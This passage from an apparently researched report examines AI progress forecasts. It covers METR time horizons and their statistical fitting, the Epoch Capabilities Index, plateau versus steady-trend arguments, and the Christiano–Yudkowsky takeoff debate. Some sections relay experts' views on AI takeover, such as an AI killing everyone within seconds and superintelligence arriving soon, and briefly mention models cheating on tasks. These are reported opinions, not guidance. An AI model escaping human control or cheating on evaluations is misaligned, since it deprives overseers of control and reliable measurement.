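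| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The authors call their comparison of the curves unfair because they fitted them in different ways. They also scored every curve on the same models they had fitted it to, and their product models have more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential. Multiplying the two parts is an assumption that still needs testing, and two parts are few for a technology with so many ingredients. The authors consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are. The machine learning conference ICML later listed the paper as *Position*, with a firmer title stating that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, though the abstract still disclaimed any rigorous forecast.

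### How the scoring favours the S-curve

The table's ranking reflects how the researchers fitted the curves as well as which shape suits the data. The team tuned only the single S-curve to minimise the error shown in the table. It fitted the product curves to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon. A single S-curve is a special case of the product of two, with the reasoning part set to zero, so the product could not have done worse if the team had fitted both to minimise the table's error. Yet its error is seven times as large. Similarly, the product of two exponentials includes METR's plain exponential as a special case, but its error is eight times as large.

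Measuring the error in minutes also means that the early models barely affect the fit. An S-curve with a ceiling of 215 minutes and the paper's turning point can pass exactly through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, and close to most of the other recent models. In March 2023, the same curve puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 12 seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of 26, but the gap is only 5.2 minutes, so it adds no more to the error than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 3% would. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would be almost five doublings.

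The same arithmetic also counts against the exponential. If METR's curve had matched 12 of the models perfectly and missed the latest three by 29% each, its error would be about 340, the figure in the table. METR's own margin of error is much wider than 29%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

Epoch AI avoided the in-sample problem by testing its candidate curves on data it had held back from the fit. It found that progress sped up with reasoning models, which fits the Pennsylvania team's explanation of the recent gains but can't show how long the cause will last.

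### The implied ceiling and the models of 2026

Claude Opus 4.5 isn't among the 15 models, although METR added it to its results on 19 December, before the preprint appeared on 9 February. METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes, while a curve like the one above gives about 175 minutes for late November, when Anthropic released the model. This gap alone would not refute the ceiling, since METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours.

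Later results do refute it. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with an estimate of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is more than three times the implied ceiling, and even the low end of the error range, 5 hours, is above it. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks before these estimates, and the change raised some scores. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 138 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% would put it a little above five hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate.

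The product of two S-curves fits somewhat better because it starts to flatten later. From 173 minutes in November 2025, a doubling every seven months leads to about six hours by July 2026, roughly where the product was expected to diverge from METR's exponential. With base ability nearly flat and reasoning halfway to its limit, the product could then about double once more, to some 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February. Mythos Preview's 16 hours are above the limit, but not by enough to rule out the curve, given errors of this size. We can't tell from METR's chart whether reasoning started to slow in June 2026, because its readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

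Other evidence goes against the claim that base ability flattened in late 2024. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out any reasoning, the condition that counts as base ability in the Pennsylvania team's model. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such time horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. These tasks differ from METR's, so the minutes aren't comparable, but growth this far ahead of forecast is hard to reconcile with base ability having stopped improving two years earlier. It is also a problem for Marcus's argument, since the model improved even without a long chain of reasoning.

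### Why stacked S-curves can look exponential

The team's more modest claim, that a plateau is compatible with the data, has held up better. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results task by task in early 2026, using a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It tried four curves for ability: a straight line (which means exponential growth in time horizon), two that accelerated, and one that levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line reached month-long tasks in September 2028, and the faster of the accelerating curves reached them in November 2027. The curve that levelled off almost never reached them. However, when the analysis let a curve bend either way, an upward bend fitted the data better.

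The idea of stacked S-curves also explains how a plateau could arrive without warning. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by 8 over its life, slowly at first, then fast, then not at all. A second method takes off just as the first stops helping. The last two columns show what happens with and without a third method.

| Period | First method | Second method | Total with a third method | Total without one |
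|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 384 | 64 |

With the third method, the total grows by a factor of two to three in every period and would look nearly straight on a logarithmic chart. Up to period 4, the two totals are identical, so an analyst who had only the totals could not tell whether growth would continue. Knowing that the second method was close to its limit, and that nothing was ready to replace it, would allow a good guess. The argument for a plateau therefore depends much more on knowledge of the methods than on fitting curves.

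### Earlier predictions of a wall

The best-known phrase in this debate comes from the title of Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. Developers of language models were then relying on scaling laws, the finding that a model's predictions of text improve steadily with more data and computing power. Marcus replied that these were observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words was different from understanding. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and ended it with "You are now dead." Research on models larger than GPT-3 had found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Marcus wrote that AI might already be running into scaling limits.

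The industry scorned the essay. Sam Altman responded by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", as Fortune (2025) recalled. Gains from pretraining had not yet run out when OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after the essay. The model's time horizon of about four minutes was eight times that of GPT-3.5.

Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is still open and hard to test, because companies stopped relying on pretraining alone before anyone could find out how far it would go. In his own later review, Marcus conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work. Bill Gates also declared a limit early, telling a German newspaper in 2023 that scalable AI had "reached a plateau", according to Futurism's *Long Way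 to The Top*.

In November 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that companies were adding chips at the same rate as before without getting the same improvement in intelligence. The same month, The Information, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model Orion showed GPT improvements were slowing. A press report quoted by Econlib said that Orion struggled with coding questions it had not been trained on, and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, took the news as proof that he had been right, and predicted that the financial bubble might burst.

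The reports seem to have been correct about pretraining as companies then practised it. Progress still sped up, because the replacement was already available. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 two months earlier, and METR's figures rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December to 94 for o3 in April. This episode fits the theory of successive methods best, but it also shows how the theory can mislead a forecaster. Marcus diagnosed the old method correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about AI, even though the new method was already public.

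In August 2025, people were disappointed with GPT-5. Newport was pessimistic that month because he thought refining existing models could bring only small improvements. Marcus told Newport that he heard few companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones. Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at Edinburgh quoted by Futurism, thought GPT-5 might bring an end to ever more complicated models.

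On METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's time horizon in under four months, and Opus 4.6 had at least tripled it by February. No new method as big as reasoning models came out during that time. Developers got more out of RL and tool-using agents, the kind of refinement Newport had expected little from. This is consistent with the Pennsylvania team's model, in which reasoning was on the steepest part of its curve at the time. But if that model is right, the slump of August 2025 was not a sign of a limit. In both 2022 and 2025, critics thought a method was exhausted when it still had several doublings left.

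Premature predictions of a levelling-off are common outside AI too. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of official solar power forecasts, which kept predicting one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suggests that anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has run for t years has a t/(t + s) chance of running for at least s more years. Counting from 2019, AI's rise had lasted seven years by 2026, so its chance of ending within the next two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

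The rule's forecast depends on the starting date. As Alexander states it, the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was in September 2024, when the first reasoning model was released, the faster trend was only 20 months old when he wrote in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years rises to 55%. That change could be a plateau, a return to the older, slower pace, or a further acceleration.

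Marcus has meanwhile shifted his emphasis towards money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argued on 13 November that training costs keep rising while competition pushes prices down, and cited a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. He allowed that reliability might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. On this view, progress could level off without reaching a technical limit if investors stopped paying for new models.

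## The case for a steady trend with slow effects

Some people expect AI progress to speed up sharply, and others expect it to level off. A third group sees no reason to expect either. They think AI has improved quickly and fairly smoothly for years, that changes feel sudden mainly because people weren't following the trend, and that new models affect the world well after they appear.

Dario Amodei agrees that the trend is steady but expects enormous effects within a few years. There are two separate arguments for slower effects, one about superintelligence and one about how inventions spread.

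### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Researchers have argued about its speed since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky online, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected takeoff to resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next.

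In 2018 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test for slow takeoff that economists could apply to ordinary statistics. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

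"Slow" is therefore a misleading word for Christiano's slow takeoff. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared his test with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would probably count as moderate for Bostrom. Its growth also accelerates rather than staying steady, since each doubling takes less time than the one before. But it rules out a sudden leap from an ordinary economy to an unrecognisable one.

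In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano described the disagreement as mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then. He expected an AI that could raise annual growth to perhaps 50% to arrive years before one that could double output in a year.

Yudkowsky disagreed in a long written exchange with Christiano in 2021. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no measurable boom beforehand. He was confident that the economy would not double over four years before it first doubled in one year, if an AI taking the solar system apart in a few days counted as that one-year doubling.

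His best-known analogy is human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to a species that went to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution did not select apes for their ability to develop technology. AI developers work directly on useful skills, so they should get useful results along the way.

One forecast from the exchange has been resolved. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought the result unlikely, and a fast, steady trend could have produced it as easily as a jump.

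Even a takeoff that passes Christiano's test might feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. Set human output at a constant 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
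| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and would more than double if human output also grew by 1% a year. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, even though annual growth rose from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as humans. Total output would have risen by only about half in the four years before that, so the same smooth process would count as a fast takeoff.

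### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano is now far more alarmed than his old position would suggest. In November 2026, soon after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, he spoke as a private citizen to Patel (2026) in *We could be 12 months away from AIs*. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down.

Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to move more slowly than it did, and that this had been clear a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's reasons for changing his mind again that autumn. One was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research. The other was METR's report on Anthropic, which he thought was consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled in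 six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power.

That same month, he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence of a slowdown coming within four years, though he granted that the current pace could not last forever. He thought it reasonably likely that progress would continue for another ten years before any slowdown. He argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and that machine learning might be next, though he conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power.

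His numbers, including the one-in-three estimate, are judgements and should be treated with caution. In the lectures, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could give the probability of an AI takeover, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion.

It also fits badly with what he expected in 2018. If superintelligence arrives in late 2027, it will almost certainly have come before the boom that weaker AI was supposed to cause. If world output had grown by 3% a year for the three years to late 2026, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth year to complete a four-year doubling. The test could still come out either way, because it compares two doublings of output, and output could lag behind superintelligence while new factories and power stations are built.

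Christiano was wrong mainly about how much of the economy the earlier, weaker models would change. His view about capability has held up better. Models have improved through a long series of releases, each building on the last, although researchers dispute whether Claude Mythos Preview was on trend.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor explain that lag in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed the world. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

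The argument depends on separating four stages that discussions of AI progress often run together. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates them with software:

- Methods: researchers develop large language models.
- Products: companies build those models into an AI code editor.
- Early adoption: individuals use the editor to make simple apps.
- Adaptation: software becomes extremely personalised, because it is now so cheap to make.

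Rapid progress in AI models doesn't mean that products and their adoption will advance as quickly. An AI company can release a better model every few months, but turning it into a product people can rely on takes longer, and so does finding out what the product is good for. A hospital or a bank must then decide who checks the output, who is liable for mistakes and which jobs to reorganise. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that the process will take decades because so many things have to go right between a rise in capability and an economic effect.

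On this account, time horizons and benchmark scores measure methods, so one could accept that a steeper line on METR's chart shows a real break in methods without expecting a break in employment or growth. For the same reason, the thesis does not require progress to level off. Some readers became more receptive to it after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cautioned that they might not have understood it.

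Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied the idea to particular occupations. *At a glance* lists a February 2026 essay, written with Justin Curl, on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper, and a June essay on why coding agents have not replaced software engineers and won't. The claim about engineers is bold, and easier to prove wrong than a general forecast spanning decades.

In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) qualified the thesis in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity came along, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also expected future jobs to be radically different.

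By November the tone had changed further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote of a turbulent period and dramatic institutional change, and announced STABL, a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They kept their central claim that how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than the pace of AI progress will.

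### How smooth progress produces a sudden change in use

To be believable, both accounts must explain why so many programmers felt a break in late 2025. A simple calculation shows how they could have felt one even if progress was steady.

Suppose a coding agent must complete 100 steps in a row, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If the chance of such a mistake at each step is e, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

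P = (1 − e)^100.

Suppose the error rate falls steadily, halving every six months. A programmer needs an hour to do the job by hand. Briefing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job by hand. The average time with the agent is then 20 + 60 × (1 − P) minutes, where P is the probability that the agent succeeds.

| Months | Success per step | Success on 100 steps | Average time with the agent (minutes) |
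|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.02% | 80 |
| 6 | 96% | 2% | 79 |
| 12 | 98% | 13% | 72 |
| 18 | 99% | 37% | 58 |
| 24 | 99.5% | 61% | 44 |
| 30 | 99.75% | 78% | 33 |

For the first year, using the agent wastes time, and improvements make almost no difference. It breaks even shortly before month 18, when it succeeds at a third of its jobs. A year later it saves nearly half an hour per job, even though its success rate per step rose by less than one percentage point in that year.

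The same agent would show no break on METR's chart. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69/e, so the number doubles each time the error rate halves. If each step represents the same amount of human work, the time horizon grows exponentially throughout.

Purchases made by AI agents may be a real case of steady gains in capability producing a sudden jump in use. Zvi reported in late November 2026 that these purchases had grown 80-fold in three months, as agents became good enough for ordinary consumers to find them helpful. Even if the time horizon doubles every three months, it would only have doubled once over that period. The purchases started from a tiny base, so their growth had no visible effect on the economy.

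Unlike the agent in the example, real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, and their mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of task. The threshold also depends on the user. A hobbyist may accept an agent that fails two times in three, but a bank that lets one move customers' money might insist on 99.9% success. For a 100-step job, that means an error rate of about 0.001% per step, which the agent in the example would reach about five years after the hobbyist started using it.

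Users with different thresholds switch at different times, which helps explain how each user can change habits within weeks while the economy takes years to change. These differences also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no single level of capability will have sudden effects everywhere. The support is weaker if many important uses turn out to have similar thresholds.

### Forecasts that fit this view

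Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in his November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo. Patel had first asked the narrower question of how soon to expect extreme superintelligence. Erdil said the answer depended mainly on whether a software-only singularity was likely. In that scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but AI keeps finding ways to use them more efficiently. Each gain speeds up the next until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months.

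Erdil put the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, because he thought the evidence was too thin to support a higher estimate. He still expected AI to improve in that time, and predicted that by the end of 2027 it would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

A larger group gave later dates for a different milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

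The panel answered before the autumn's proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members might give earlier dates now. Superforecasters had also been too cautious about time horizons in 2026. Erdil had seen all this evidence and still said 2040. But his forecast and the panel's cover only what AI will be able to do. If Narayanan is right about the lag, the effects on the wider economy would come later still.

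### Where a steady exponential leads

The main objection is that a steady trend can still lead to something unprecedented. METR originally estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings, or four years. If that doubling time holds, without any acceleration, AI would be doing year-long software projects by 2030, at least of the kind METR tests. Christiano went further in Toronto, saying that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years, thinking far faster than the best humans and outperforming them at everything.

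In response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI is not normal technology* also argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this wouldn't make AI like past technologies. Electricity spread slowly, and people had to do the work of installing it. A sufficiently capable AI could help a company reorganise itself, train its staff and write the safety case for the regulator, which would shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on.

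Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they never denied the size of the transformation. They compare it with the industrial revolutions, but dispute that people will have little time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will simply remove the obstacles "technological determinism". Liability, trust and the right to make decisions don't depend only on intelligence, and even a brilliant adviser cannot give itself legal authority. There is also some evidence that the trend on the chart overstates progress in the workplace, since Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark extrapolations imply.

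This is a good answer for hospitals, courts and banks. It is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, without waiting for customers or regulators. That makes the exception Narayanan made in July very important. If recursive self-improvement happens inside a few companies while everyone else is still adapting to older models, slow adoption will keep the economy growing at an ordinary pace until superintelligence arrives, much as Yudkowsky predicted in 2021, but it will not prevent a sudden takeoff.

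## How AI progress is measured and where the measures fail

People who argue for a break, a plateau or a steady trend mostly rely on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both are estimates from statistical models rather than direct measurements, so an error in the model can make AI progress appear to speed up or slow down when it hasn't.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

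METR starts with a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it released in January 2026 has 228. According to Alexander Barry's research note for METR (2026), 66 come from a set of very short tasks, 157 from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks, and five from RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning. A very short task, such as a question about a programming language's syntax, takes a person a few seconds. At the other end, Lee describes an eight-hour task that involves writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program for testing share trades.

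METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. It times them and takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

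Next, the AI model attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks down towards zero on long ones. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each AI model, a computer searches for the h and β that make that model's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

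At 80% success the odds are four to one, and solving the equation for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate of h is 11 hours 59 minutes, and its published figures imply a slope of about 0.6. Since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, the 80% time horizon is about 71 minutes. The same curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
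| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The hours describe how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

To get a margin of error, METR redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. It then plots each model's time horizon, h, against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fitting doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the time horizons to grow exponentially.

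### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and some within months, so no single one covers the whole history of language models. The ECI joins many of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible results were missing. Their equation is

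score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Suppose that two benchmarks both have α = 1, and that a model scores 73% on one and 27% on the other. The equation places the model's ability one unit above the difficulty of the easier benchmark and one unit below that of the harder one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Suppose a second model has taken only the harder test and scored 50%. Its ability equals that test's difficulty, which is one unit above the first model's ability, and the equation predicts that it would score 88% on the easier test. Real scores never fit the equation perfectly, so a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones.

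The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's unit or its zero point. Doubling every ability (C) and difficulty (D) while halving every slope leaves every predicted score the same, and so does adding 100 to every C and D, because their difference doesn't change. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, one of the older benchmarks, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the zero is arbitrary. At most, one can compare gaps and say that a rise of 20 points is twice a rise of 10.

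The index also sums up each model in one number. This works fairly well, but Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking.

The ECI and the time horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. In their fit, the time horizon doubles with each rise of about 0.19 units in ability.

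### Whether every tenfold rise is the same size

On METR's chart, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. This comparison is fair only if each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount, as METR assumes in fitting its curve.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any shape, as long as longer tasks never became easier on average. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a typical 25-minute task is hardly more difficult than a typical 3-minute one. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore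 a much smaller achievement than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

They checked the new curve by repeatedly hiding about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. The new curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures, although for most individual models the difference was too small to be certain. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

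Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth that METR observed. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates, the results were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, and closer to them than the corrected time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore record ability well but use misleading units over one part of its range.

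Frontier models crossed that stretch in 2023 and 2024, as time horizons rose from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40. Steady improvement in those years would look like a leap on a chart of corrected time horizons. The gains of 2025 and 2026 came above 30 minutes, where tenfold rises are more comparable with one another. But METR's tasks stop at 30 hours, and nobody knows how time horizon relates to ability beyond that. If the relation flattens again there, time horizons could rise sharply while ability barely changes.

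### The shortage of long tasks

A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper said, in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that the team made about as few tasks as it could with acceptable error bars, because good tasks cost so much to make. This was enough while the best models had time horizons of an hour. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as already "nearly saturated".

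Timing people on still longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it would require a good programmer who could spare a month. METR's November 2026 update added tasks with much longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

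Tasks that a model passes about half the time are the most useful for estimating its time horizon. In a logistic fit, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. That is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.02 when the model passes 98% of the time, so the many short tasks, which it almost always passes, add very little. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR also needs tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its estimate had a wide margin of error, from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or about two years of progress at METR's original pace. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

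Barry's note shows how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | About 9 h |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Correct for those errors and leave out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

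Oddly, better performance on short tasks gives a lower score, because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. A failure on a task to which the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success is penalised ten times as heavily as a failure on a task with even odds. When a strong model fails a few trivial tasks, the method flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. Without those failures, the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 would almost double, to more than two hours.

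The 80% figures are therefore even less secure than the 50% ones. Most of the alternative curves that Barry tried raised them, by up to 100%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes instead that METR's 80% time horizons are roughly ten times too long, because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's published figure for Opus 4.6 is 71 minutes, but the two corrections would give anything from about 7 minutes to more than 2 hours, so a manager cannot rely on 71 minutes as the length of job that the model has an 80% chance of completing.

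All the 50% estimates in the table lie within METR's margin of error, and the lowest is only a little more than one doubling below the published figure. A gap that size matters a great deal when judging what Opus 4.6 can do, but much less when judging a trend that runs from seconds to hours.

### Witkin on the tasks and the people who timed them

In January 2026, Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objected to the tasks, to their possible presence in training data, and most of all to how METR timed humans.

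METR scored its tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as changing conditions or mistakes with serious consequences. None of the models in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thought METR should have made this its main result. METR accepts that agents do worse on messy tasks.

Witkin also reported that about a third of all HCAST tasks had public solutions, which models might have memorised. Barry later tested the effect by excluding the 34 public tasks from the newer set. Most models' 50% time horizons rose or fell by 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, nearly all of it because of four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on those 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in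 its own simple checks. Memorisation therefore seems a poor explanation for the overall trend, though a handful of tasks can greatly change the estimate for a single model.

Witkin's criticism of the human completion times is harder to dismiss. The original paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. METR found the participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more. It also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin describes these bonuses, but they weaken his point about incentives.

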